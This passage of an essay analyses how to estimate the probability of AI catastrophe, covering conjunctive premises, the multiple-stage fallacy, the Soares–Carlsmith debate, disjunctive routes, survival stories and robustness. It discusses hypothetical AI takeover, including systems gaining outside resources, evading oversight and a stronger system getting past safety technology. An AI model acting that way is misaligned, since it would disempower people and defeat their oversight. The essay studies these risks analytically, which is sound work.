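A premise that the argument doesn't need adds nothing to the conclusion's uncertainty, unless someone counts it by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument with four premises, p, q, r and s, whose conclusion is that p and at least one of q and r are true. The premises' uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, so the conclusion's uncertainty seems to be as high as their sum, 9/11. But the conclusion follows without s, and dropping s lowers the limit to 5/11. Since the argument needs only one of q and r, Adams counts each at half weight, which lowers the limit to 3/11. People defending a position often add every supporting claim they can think of, and a critic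 who treats all of them as required will make the position look much weaker than it is.

### The same calculation for audiences

The arithmetic for probabilities also applies to the share of people who accept every premise of an argument. Suppose that 80% of an audience accepts each premise, and that rejecting one makes a person neither more nor less likely to reject another. Then 64% of the audience (0.8 × 0.8) accepts both premises of a two-premise argument, but only about 26% (0.8⁶) accepts all the premises of a six-premise argument. So most of an audience can reject at least one premise even when a large majority accepts each one.

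People's doubts about different premises are seldom independent, and without independence the share who accept every premise can vary widely. Edgington illustrates the limits with two broken matches laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. If the matches are 0.9 and 0.8 long, they must overlap by between 0.7 and 0.8, the length of the shorter one. If the box represents the audience and each match represents the people who accept one premise, then when two premises have 80% support each, between 60% and 80% of the audience must accept both. With six such premises, the share who accept all of them can still be as high as 80%, if the same people reject all six. It can also be zero, because the six groups of 20% who reject each premise could together include everyone.

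AGI sceptics probably tend to reject several premises together, for two reasons. First, a single belief can count against several premises, as Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can limit AI systems' power does. Second, later premises can depend on earlier ones. Someone who thinks that nobody will be able to build the systems in question by 2070 has to deny that such systems will do enormous damage or disempower humanity by then. When a pollster asks about each premise separately, without asking people to suppose the earlier ones are true, one doubt about timing shows up as several rejections.

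To see how much clustering matters, suppose that 15 people in an audience of 100 are AGI sceptics who reject all six premises, and that 5 of the other 85 reject any given premise, independently of their views on the rest. Each premise still has 80% support, but 59% of the audience accepts all six, compared with 26% if every rejection were independent. For an argument with two premises, the figure rises from 64% to 75%. The shorter argument still wins wider agreement, but its advantage falls from 38 percentage points to 16. These numbers are invented, and measuring the real overlap would require a survey that records each person's answers to all the premises.

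Clustering also affects which premises are worth dropping. An advocate who drops one of the six wins over none of the 15 sceptics, because they still reject the other five. She has to drop every premise they reject to persuade them. Switching from the takeover argument to the misuse uplift argument roughly does this, though it doesn't persuade someone like LeCun, who disputes both.

The fact that 80% of people accept a premise doesn't make it 80% likely to be true. The overlap calculation explains why arguments with fewer premises tend to win wider agreement, but it would explain this equally well if the premises were popular mistakes. Even people who accept every premise may have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Someone who thinks each of six independent premises is 80% likely to be true might tell a pollster that she accepts them all, but she should think it only about 26% likely that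 all six are true. If she hasn't multiplied the probabilities, she may agree with the argument more than her own beliefs justify.

### Why counting premises doesn't settle anything

If premises are independent, an argument with six premises that are each 90% likely has about a 53% chance that all of them are true, compared with 25% for an argument with two premises that are each 50% likely. The longer argument does more than twice as well because each of its premises is much more probable.

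Removing a premise from an argument can't lower the probability that all its premises are true, because a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. But this rule only compares a set of premises with a smaller set taken from it. It doesn't make the misuse argument more probable than the takeover argument, even if the misuse argument assumes less, because the misuse argument has premises that the takeover argument lacks, about what stops amateurs and whether safeguards fail. Comparing the two requires estimating the probability of each.

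Once events have shown a premise to be true, it no longer lowers the estimate, however many people used to doubt it. Carlsmith gave his first two premises probabilities of 0.65 and 0.80, which together reduce his estimate by 48%, since 0.65 × 0.80 is 0.52. To illustrate, if powerful planning systems had arrived and companies clearly had strong incentives to build them, both premises would be nearly certain. His estimate would then be the product of the other four probabilities, 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. That is roughly double his original figure, with no change in his view of the later steps. The same change would raise the superforecasters' estimate only from 0.2% to 0.3%, because they hardly doubted those two premises.

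Events may not have settled these premises. The first requires AI systems to have several abilities at once, and a sceptic could accept that they have one but deny that they have another. Carlsmith's own estimate rose above 10%, but the note announcing the increase gives no new figures for the premises, so we can't assume that these events explain it.

Learning how a premise came true can also change one's credence in the later ones. Nate Soares, one of Carlsmith's critics, thinks humanity would have much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070. If AGI arrives early, someone who agrees that more time helps should also raise her credence in the later premises, which would take the total above 10%.

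### The multiple-stage fallacy

Suppose the right probability for some claim is 0.9, and a critic lists 24 steps that must all happen for it to be true. Trying to be fair, he gives each step a probability of 0.95. The product is 0.29. To reach 0.9, the steps would have to average about 0.996, and most people would feel reckless giving even one step a probability that high.

This is the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone reaches a falsely low probability by splitting a claim into many stages and multiplying badly chosen numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named it. According to Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky divides it into three mistakes, each with a different remedy.

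The first mistake is failing to condition each probability on the earlier stages. Suppose ten street lamps share a circuit, each is lit on 90% of evenings, and only the fuse ever fails. If one lamp is lit, the other nine must be too, so the chance that all ten are lit is 0.9. Multiplying ten separate 0.9s gives 0.35. The usual real example is the forecaster Nate Silver's argument that Donald Trump was unlikely to get through every stage of the Republican nomination contest. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is better at campaigning than people thought, so his chances in the later ones go up.

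The second mistake is reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Numbers like 0.6 and 0.8 seem moderate, but multiplying many of them gives an extreme answer. Harms shows that this reluctance can also produce too much pessimism. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing specific about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival is sensible for that year. Using that figure for all hundred years gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, even though the forecaster meant each estimate to be cautious.

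The third is leaving out other routes to the conclusion. A stage may be only one of several ways for something to happen, and then the product omits every case that skips that stage. Adding those cases back requires a separate calculation, which depends on how independent the routes are.

### Soares and Carlsmith

Nate Soares of MIRI accuses Carlsmith of this fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which also includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject. Six stages lead towards 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three lead towards 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith had presented his argument in both six-stage and three-stage versions, and his 5% estimate lies between these two figures. Soares worries that the probabilities in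 Carlsmith's report came mostly from the method.

Soares's own figures for the shorter version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then quickly estimated probabilities for the six premises and got 69%. Since the result had dropped only because there were more premises, he suspected that he had partly committed the fallacy himself.

Carlsmith had already taken some precautions, including a three-premise version of his argument. His credences in those premises are 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. On Soares's account, the shorter version should have given a higher probability than the six-premise one, but it didn't. This is weak evidence for Carlsmith, because he was deliberately keeping his numbers consistent and says he had grown used to thinking in six premises. A better test would be to give the two versions to different people.

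He had also reversed the premises, asking readers to estimate the chance that each step towards catastrophe doesn't happen. Soares thought this didn't help. If any one failure is enough to save humanity, someone who is unsure about six steps and puts each near 50% gets close to a 63 in 64 chance of survival, so the estimate has the same bias towards survival. Soares proposed that people also write out survival as a conjunction. Perhaps humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that is serious and competent about the problem. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his numbers, only an example of how requiring several conditions for survival lowers its estimated probability.

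Carlsmith's best reply is that some claims are conjunctive. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, it is clearly reasonable to split the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities. He thinks an argument divides naturally into a certain number of parts, and that a good version states any hidden factor linking them as a separate premise. If Trump's chances depended on whether he was an exceptionally good campaigner, the forecaster should estimate how likely that was. Any version of the AI argument has at least two parts, since the systems have to be developed and humanity has to lose to them, and Carlsmith thought three was close to the minimum.

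He also pointed out that the survival argument works only if humanity needs all three things, and nobody should be certain of that. A research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. Treating all three as necessary repeats the third mistake, but here it makes survival look too unlikely.

Carlsmith doubted that the routes to catastrophe his premises omit made up anything close to half of the total risk. If he is right, the true figure is less than double his product. That answers one part of the criticism, but it doesn't show that his conditional credences were high enough.

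Soares thought that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so if AI did that much damage, it would very likely go on to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic to this argument and had been thinking about revising his figure for disempowerment. Raising it from 40% to 60%, for example, would increase his overall estimate from about 5% to almost 8%. He agreed that a few factors could make several premises true together, including a very fast increase in AI capabilities and general incompetence in governments. But he saw no such link between how hard the technical problem is and how soon the systems arrive.

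Much of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith is about how people would respond to warnings, not about multiplying probabilities. Soares expects people to ignore them, and cites Covid, a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics that he didn't expect to stop even the riskiest research on viruses. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but mentioned Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that people did react to. He thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and perhaps to threats of war against countries that kept building AI. Soares agreed that such an event might change things, but thought it too specific to be likely. A reader who agrees with Soares here should raise her credence in disempowerment, however many stages the argument has.

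The superforecasters' median answers for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but when Good Judgment asked directly for the chance that all six were true, the answer was 1%. The 0.2% is therefore a poor summary of what the group believed. We would expect a fivefold gap like this if people don't fully assume the earlier premises are true when they estimate each later one. The use of medians could also explain the gap, because the middle answer on each premise may come from a different person, and the product of those answers need not match anybody's view.

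### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy blogger, later made a similar calculation in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone. As Harms reports it, the blogger divided the path to catastrophe into five stages. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds such systems. If somebody does, he gave a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough, and if it doesn't, a 70% chance that better methods will. If both fail, he gave a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down, and if they don't, a 20% chance that the systems cannot defeat humanity. Catastrophe needs all five protections to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

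He knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He had estimated each stage assuming the earlier protections had failed, and he noted that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply when an argument needs many things to go right. Even at 2.6%, he thought the situation was dire and wanted the world to do much more about it.

Harms replied that saying "this is conditional" doesn't make it so, and he found all three mistakes in the estimate. Bentham's Bulldog had recommended taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging from general experience rather than the details of the case. Harms thinks this makes no sense for a late stage, which can be judged only by imagining in detail a world where the earlier stages went badly. He also listed routes that the five stages leave out, including a gradual loss of human influence and a single rogue system that threatens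 everyone with a weapon even though most systems are safe. The stages also leave out misuse, which Bentham's Bulldog had separately put at 8%, about three times his figure for misalignment.

Harms seems right about the conditioning, at least for the second and third stages. If ordinary training has failed to make very capable systems safe, the problem is harder than the blogger expected, which is a reason to doubt that better methods will work. Yet the blogger gave both approaches a 70% chance of working. If he lowered the chance that better methods work to 50%, the chance of a successful shutdown to 40%, and the chance that the systems prove too weak to 10%, the result would be 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 7%. These numbers are only illustrative, and someone who thinks early failures would frighten governments into acting might raise the chance of a successful shutdown instead.

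### Multiplying without the fallacy

Multiplying is still valid, because the chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. If the stages are all necessary and each credence is conditional on the earlier stages, the product is exactly the probability that they are all true. Splitting a claim into 24 stages doesn't distort the estimate if someone can honestly assign 0.996 to each one. When the answer looks too low, the calculation may include a stage that the conclusion doesn't need or a credence that ignores the earlier stages.

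Before estimating each premise, it helps to describe the world in which the earlier premises have come true and ask what people there would have learned. It also helps to estimate the conclusion directly and compare it with the product of the premises' probabilities, as Good Judgment did. If the two differ by a factor of five, at least one of them is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. If survival or safety also depends on several things, it needs its own conjunctive argument, with a floor calculated in the same way.

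Sceptics and advocates should apply the same checks to the misuse argument. Someone who gave each of its six premises a modest 0.5 would get 1 in 64, the same result Soares thought modesty would give a reader of Carlsmith. That number would be low partly because of the fallacy, since the misuse premises are linked too. If an amateur is held back by a lack of knowledge that AI can supply, he probably couldn't get the same help from a search engine, or he would have it already. So once a listener grants the premise about the bottleneck, the premise about other sources should lower the overall probability very little. Someone who multiplies six cautious numbers for takeover but judges misuse by its one-sentence version will find misuse more probable, partly because they used two different methods.

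## Combining several routes to harm and testing their independence

The probability that all of an argument's premises are true is a minimum for the probability of its conclusion, because the conclusion could also come true in some other way. An advocate can raise this minimum by adding other routes to the same conclusion. The increase depends on how much the routes overlap.

### The arithmetic of "or"

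Suppose there are three routes to some disaster, and each leads to it in 10 out of 100 equally likely futures. If no future contains more than one route, the disaster happens in 30 futures, so its probability is 30%. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of disaster. If the same 10 futures contain all three routes, the probability is only 10%, the same as for one route alone.

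For two routes, A and B, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

We subtract P(A and B) because adding P(A) to P(B) double-counts the futures that contain both routes. With any number of routes, the combined probability is at least that of the most probable route and at most the sum of the routes' probabilities.

Routes often overlap because they share a premise. Suppose all three routes require AI systems to become far more capable than they are now. A listener thinks this is 20% likely, and that if it happens, each route has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a 10% chance (0.2 × 0.5), but the chance of at least one is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³), or 17.5%. An advocate could add a hundred more routes that share this premise without taking the total above 20%, because none of them can happen unless the premise is true. For a sceptic who thinks the premise is 2% likely, the total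 can't go above 2%.

A sceptic may learn more from one route to harm that doesn't need the premise he doubts than from ten that do. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of catastrophe at 2.6% from misalignment and 8% from misuse. The combined risk is between 8% and 10.6%, depending on how much the two overlap, and most of it comes from misuse.

### Soares's case that ruin is disjunctive

Nate Soares thinks ruin from AI is the default and survival is the small target. In 2022 he noticed that some people thought he saw catastrophe as the small target, one that humanity would have to be unlucky to hit. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's list of conditions, which must all hold for a catastrophe, with Soares's list, where any one condition can cause it. It also calls both models simplifications, since a real disaster might require conditions A and B together,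 or C alone.

Soares begins with what has to go right. The world has to be in a state where somebody can use AI to prevent disaster, so a leading organisation needs enough time and governments must not get in its way. Researchers have to solve alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and do much of the work before they have a dangerous system to study. The organisation that builds the system has to notice warning signs, tell real solutions from fake ones and keep its methods from leaking. Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%, not counting misuse.

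He anticipated the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the conditions are linked, mainly through humanity's general competence, so a world that meets one is more likely to meet the others. Listing more conditions therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he is pessimistic about humanity's competence too, partly because of how the US government handled testing and protective equipment during Covid.

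For this argument to work, each failure on the list has to be enough to cause ruin even if everything else goes well. Soares admits that some successes can make up for failures elsewhere, and that a very good technical solution might work even in the hands of a mediocre team. If so, a mediocre team is not a separate route to ruin. The list also depends on the premise that a misaligned system would defeat humanity, as a commenter pointed out at the time. That is close to the premise the superforecasters doubted most when they answered Carlsmith's questions.

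A reply to Soares, *AI Doom Is Not (Only) Disjunctive*, finds several of his conditions quite likely to hold. Its author gives over 95%, for instance, to there being some way of using early AGI to prevent disaster, if the other conditions are met. The reply then treats each AGI project separately. For one project to cause a catastrophe, four things have to happen:

1. The system has goals that give it a reason to take over.
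2. Its developers fail to align it.
3. It gets access to resources in the outside world.
4. It is powerful enough to win.

For the first AGI project, the author gives the four steps probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, each assuming the earlier steps happen. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 5.25%. Even much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% give only about 45%. But people will probably go on to build many such systems, and a catastrophe from any of them is enough, so the risk across all projects is disjunctive even though the risk from each one is conjunctive. The author puts the overall risk at about 25%.

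That figure depends on more than the number of projects. The combined risk would be about 28% for six independent projects, each as risky as the first, and 93% for fifty. The author expects very many projects, but also expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and the later ones to be safer, as people get better at aligning and monitoring AI systems. Someone who thinks later projects will be more reckless should end up well above 25%.

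Dividing the risk this way affects what to work on. If the first project is fairly safe and most of the danger comes later, it matters more to find alignment methods that still work on stronger systems and to limit who can build those systems.

### Why the label settles nothing

The traveller in the earlier example catches her flight if the taxi turns up and the motorway is clear, which happens on 60 mornings out of 100. She misses it if the taxi doesn't turn up or the motorway is blocked. The taxi doesn't turn up on 10 mornings, and the motorway is blocked on 30 of the other 90, so she misses it on 40. The conjunction that describes catching the flight and the disjunction that describes missing it use the same facts and probabilities.

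The general rule is De Morgan's law. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", and "not (A or B)" means the same as "(not A) and (not B)".

Someone could make missing the flight sound unlikely by describing it as a conjunction in which the traveler has to reach the airport late and the plane has to leave without her. If planes never wait, describing it this way doesn't change the probability. The reply to Soares makes the same point about events in general.

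Calling AI catastrophe "conjunctive" or "disjunctive" gives no reason to think it likely or unlikely. Its likelihood depends on the probability of each part and on how the parts are connected.

### Survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, like Soares, think the risk is serious and ask what would have to go right. But in their model any one of several things could save humanity, which makes survival the disjunction.

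They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes near-extinction and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, and the period is a few thousand years. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways this could happen, which they call survival stories:

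- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each story faces a different difficulty. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country has a reason to keep developing AI. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources, which makes alignment harder. Even a small yearly chance that oversight fails adds up over thousands of years.

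Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if every slice has a hole in its path. To calculate the chance of destruction, a reader estimates the chance that each story fails if the earlier ones have failed, then multiplies the four numbers. The table applies this to five invented readers, and its middle columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

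| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. (Cappelen and colleagues describe this as the ratio between the two readers' chances of survival, but those differ only by a factor of about three.)

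They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% sure that one of the plateaus will save us. That leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, so to keep the chance of destruction below 5% you need to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. This usefully challenges sceptics, who often criticise other people's forecasts of catastrophe without explaining how they expect humanity to avoid one. Narayanan and Kapoor do explain this. Their auditing, monitoring and limits on access come closest to oversight, so the question for them is how reliable they expect those measures to be.

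But the numbers in the table depend heavily on how many stories there are. Someone who gives every story 50% gets 6.25% with four stories, 25% with two and 1.6% with six. Soares found this problem in Carlsmith's method.

The stories also overlap. Cappelen and colleagues concede that alignment and oversight face partly the same difficulties, because AI systems in conflict with people will also be harder to supervise. A moderate optimist who accepts this might lower the estimated chance that oversight works from 50% to 20% in a world where alignment has failed. The optimist's estimate of the chance of destruction would then rise from 6.25% to 10%.

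In a commentary on the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that the list may leave out some ways of surviving. For example, there might be many powerful AI systems with bad goals, each keeping the others from taking over. Leaving out a way of surviving makes destruction look too likely, so he treats the result as an upper bound, and the result of an argument like Carlsmith's as a lower bound. Dung recommends calculating both, because if the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, there is a mistake somewhere. Both calculations have to be about the same event, though. Carlsmith's 5% is for a catastrophe by 2070, so it can't be compared directly with a figure for the next few thousand years.

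Dung argues that adding a category called "other survival stories" wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of stories they haven't thought of. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they accept their method gives a ceiling and are happy to add his story as a fifth, but they doubt that the ceiling is much too high. They compare it to working out whether a friend will come to a party. You might miss some strange reason for staying away, but illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of the possibilities. The comparison is probably too generous to their method, because we know from experience why people miss parties, whereas nobody has seen a civilisation deal with extremely powerful AI.

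### Arguing by cases

Instead of adding routes that don't need a disputed assumption, an advocate can sometimes show that her conclusion follows whether the assumption is true or false. This makes it a robust conclusion. (People also call a conclusion robust when several lines of evidence support it, which is a different matter.) She needs an argument by cases, such as this one for a law that requires AI developers to report serious incidents and dangerous capabilities to the government:

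1. Either AGI will arrive within ten years or it won't.
2. If it will, the government needs early warning of dangerous systems, so developers should have to report.
3. If it won't, the government still needs to know about crimes and accidents involving AI, so developers should have to report.
4. Therefore, developers should have to report.

The argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so people who disagree about that can both accept it. Suppose a legislator is 90% sure that reporting duties are justified if AGI is near and 70% sure that they are justified if it isn't. If p is her credence that AGI is near, her overall confidence in the duties is:

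0.9 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p)

This is between 70% and 90% whatever p is, so she can vote without deciding when AGI will arrive. In both cases she still has to accept the other premises, including the premise that officials will read the reports and be able to act on them.

One problem with the argument is that a sceptic who thinks AGI is an incoherent concept may reject the first premise. If "AGI will arrive within ten years" has no clear meaning, neither does its denial. The advocate can usually fix this by describing the systems by what they can do, for example "AI systems will be able to carry out a cyberattack without human help".

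The two cases may also support different laws. If AGI is near, the government mainly needs reports about systems that are still inside the laboratory. If it isn't, reports about products already in use may be enough. Just one of the two cases would support a law that covers only products, even though everyone had agreed to "reporting duties".

The argument fails most seriously when a measure that helps against one danger makes the other worse. Suppose the law made the government publish every report, including how people had got past a model's safeguards. This might help researchers who worry about losing control of AI, but it would also give criminals instructions. Someone who is 90% sure that publication is justified if takeover is the main danger, but only 20% sure if misuse is, can't support it without deciding which danger is greater. Keeping the reports confidential might restore the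 argument.

Cappelen and colleagues imagine a more disturbing case. A safety technology stops an AI system powerful enough to destroy a small city, so nobody is hurt and nobody bans further research. Developers then build a stronger system, which gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing the first accident is clearly good if AI can never become that powerful, but it might remove the best chance of getting a ban if only a ban can save humanity.

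They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, and in their reply to critics they say nothing in their proposal supports causing one. They point out that a given accident might do very little to bring about a ban, while preventing it certainly avoids the harm. They advise being ready to use any accident that does happen to argue for a ban. Even so, the example shows that the claim "safety research helps whatever you believe about AI" needs to be argued for in each case.

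### When several models agree

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether a result becomes more credible when several different models produce it. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins (1966) pointed out that every model of a living population makes false simplifications. To find out whether a result depends on them, he recommended studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a central biological assumption. If the models all give similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and he called such a result a robust theorem.

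One of his examples was the claim that species evolve to live in a wider range of conditions when their environment is uncertain. His first model had only two kinds of environment, another had a continuous range of them, and a third added a simple system of genes. All three supported the claim, so it didn't seem to depend on the number of environments or the lack of genetics.

*Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* compares this to the old advice that left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers should look for the points on which independent lies agree. The advice is useless if all the papers copied the story from one news agency.

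The philosopher William Wimsatt applied the idea to measurements and observations as well as models. He thought that checking something in several independent ways helps distinguish what is real from what one method has produced by mistake. If a thermometer, a thermal camera and your hand all indicate that a pan is hot, they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way.

Levins knew that agreement between models can mislead. Two quite different models implied that species that can multiply faster have smaller populations on average. He found that both contained the same unintended assumption, that a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster whenever it is too large for its environment. This may not be true of real animals. Adding deaths from an outside predator to the simpler model could reverse the result.

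Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models proves very little. If we know that at least one of the models is true, and they all imply a result, we can argue by cases that the result is true. But if we know they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't establish the result. They may agree only because they share an assumption. According to the abstract of a later paper, *Robustness Analysis*, Orzack and Sober regarded checking whether models agree as a way of confirming claims without evidence from the world, and thought it worked only in unusual circumstances.

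In reply, Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, argued that they had misdescribed the method. A model is usually partly true and partly false, so he divided each one into a core C, which all the models share, and a variable part V, which differs between them. Suppose that C together with V₁ implies a result R, and that C together with V₂ also implies R. Then:

C and (V₁ or V₂) implies R

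If V₁ and V₂ are the only possibilities, C implies R by itself. If there are others, the models still give some reason to think that C usually implies R, and that reason is stronger the more possibilities the models cover.

Levins's reply works, but it doesn't answer the main part of the objection. Agreement among the models shows that R depends on C and not on the details, but not that C is true. Levins agreed that establishing C requires observation. *Robustness Analysis* later defended the method with a new account of how it works. Other philosophers have argued that we can reasonably be more confident in a result after learning that it doesn't depend on an unrealistic detail, and that whether to call this "confirmation" is mostly a question of terminology.

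Stories about AI takeover describe several routes to it. In one, a single system seizes power. In another, thousands of systems cooperate, and in a third, companies gradually hand over control until people can't get it back. If all three are plausible, the danger doesn't depend on the details of any one of them, which is a good answer to the objection that a particular story is far-fetched. But all three require very capable AI systems with goals of their own, so someone who doubts that such systems will exist has no more reason to believe in a takeover after hearing three stories than after hearing one.

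### Arguments that are not separate routes

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has published a list of arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and says that many of them are not independent. One argument compares humanity to a species that meets a more intelligent one. Another is that AI systems may be so much faster than people that people lose control. These largely describe the same event, while the argument that AI will help people build catastrophic tools describes a different one.

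The list also includes the argument that many experts are worried. Their worry is evidence that some route to catastrophe exists, not a route itself, and they may have become worried because of the other arguments on the list. Adding this argument's probability to those of the other arguments would be a mistake.

Counting such arguments separately can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose a reader thinks each of ten arguments has a 5% chance of describing a catastrophe that will happen. If she treats them as independent, she gets a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe. If they describe only three separate events, she should get about 14%. She can also make the opposite mistake and reject the whole list because of a flaw that affects only a few of the arguments.

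### A test for independence

One way to find shared premises is to ask which single discovery would defeat several routes at once. The table applies this question to takeover and two kinds of misuse, and its entries are rough judgements.

| Suppose we learned that... | Takeover | Misuse by amateurs | Misuse by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress will stall for decades | Mostly defeated | Limited to what existing systems can do | Limited to what existing systems can do |
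| Chatbots can't teach the practical skills needed to make a weapon | Little affected | Mostly defeated | Little affected |
| Developers can reliably control what their systems do | Mostly defeated | Weaker, unless attackers can remove the controls | Weaker, unless attackers can remove the controls |
| Governments respond quickly and competently to early warnings | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |

If one discovery would rule out several routes to harm, they should count as one route for anyone who expects that discovery. A person who thinks AI progress is about to stall gains almost nothing from hearing more versions of the takeover argument, but the misuse argument gives him a separate reason to worry. For someone whose optimism comes mainly from trust in governments, all three routes are closely linked. Adding the misuse argument to the takeover argument will do less to change his mind than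 evidence about how governments have handled past warnings.

LeCun rejects both arguments, but largely for different reasons, one about control and the other about practical expertise. If he were 90% sure that he is right to reject each argument, and the two judgements were independent, he should think there is a 19% chance that he is wrong about at least one.

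## Finding out who is persuaded, and by what

If people accept an argument only when they accept every premise, an argument with fewer disputed premises should persuade more of them. But someone can also agree with a conclusion because she trusts the speaker or finds the story vivid, without considering the premises, so researchers have to test on audiences whether arguments with fewer premises persuade more people. They have tested many arguments and messages about AI, but these differ in much more than their number of premises.

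### When a longer story seems more likely

Some of the best-known experiments in psychology suggest that adding claims to a story can make people believe it more. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

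People make the same mistake when they forecast. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake. They got a similar result from 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave higher probabilities than those asked only about the break.

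A detailed account of how AI systems take over might therefore seem more likely than the bare claim that they will, even though it assumes more. This reaction is partly reasonable. Someone who learns for the first time that an earthquake can cause a flood should raise her estimate of how likely floods are in general. But she would be wrong to think that a flood caused by an earthquake is more likely than a flood from any cause.

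How often people make the mistake depends on how the question is worded. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, about men with heart attacks, 65% of people made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, repeated the Linda problem and found that 58% of people working alone got it wrong. The figure fell to about a third when people were paid for correct answers, and to about a tenth when they also worked in threes. So the effect is real but weaker among people who have a reason to think carefully and someone to discuss the question with, as members of a legislative committee might.

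Maya Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, found a related mistake with bets on drawing marbles. One bet required drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, a 50% chance. Another required drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred this bet to the single draw, although its chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48%. A third bet required drawing red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. Its chance of winning was 52%, but most people preferred the single draw.

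In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) again found that people overestimate the probability of conjunctions. More experience with the separate events didn't eliminate this error, but memory aids showing each event's probability reduced it.

If people reason about premises as they do about marbles, a listener who is 90% sure of each of seven independent premises will be too confident that all seven are true, so a long argument will lose less support than it should. She will also worry too little about a danger that could come about in seven independent ways, each 10% likely. This would help explain why the superforecasters, when asked about Carlsmith's six premises together, gave them a higher probability than their separate answers implied.

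### Testing arguments on the public

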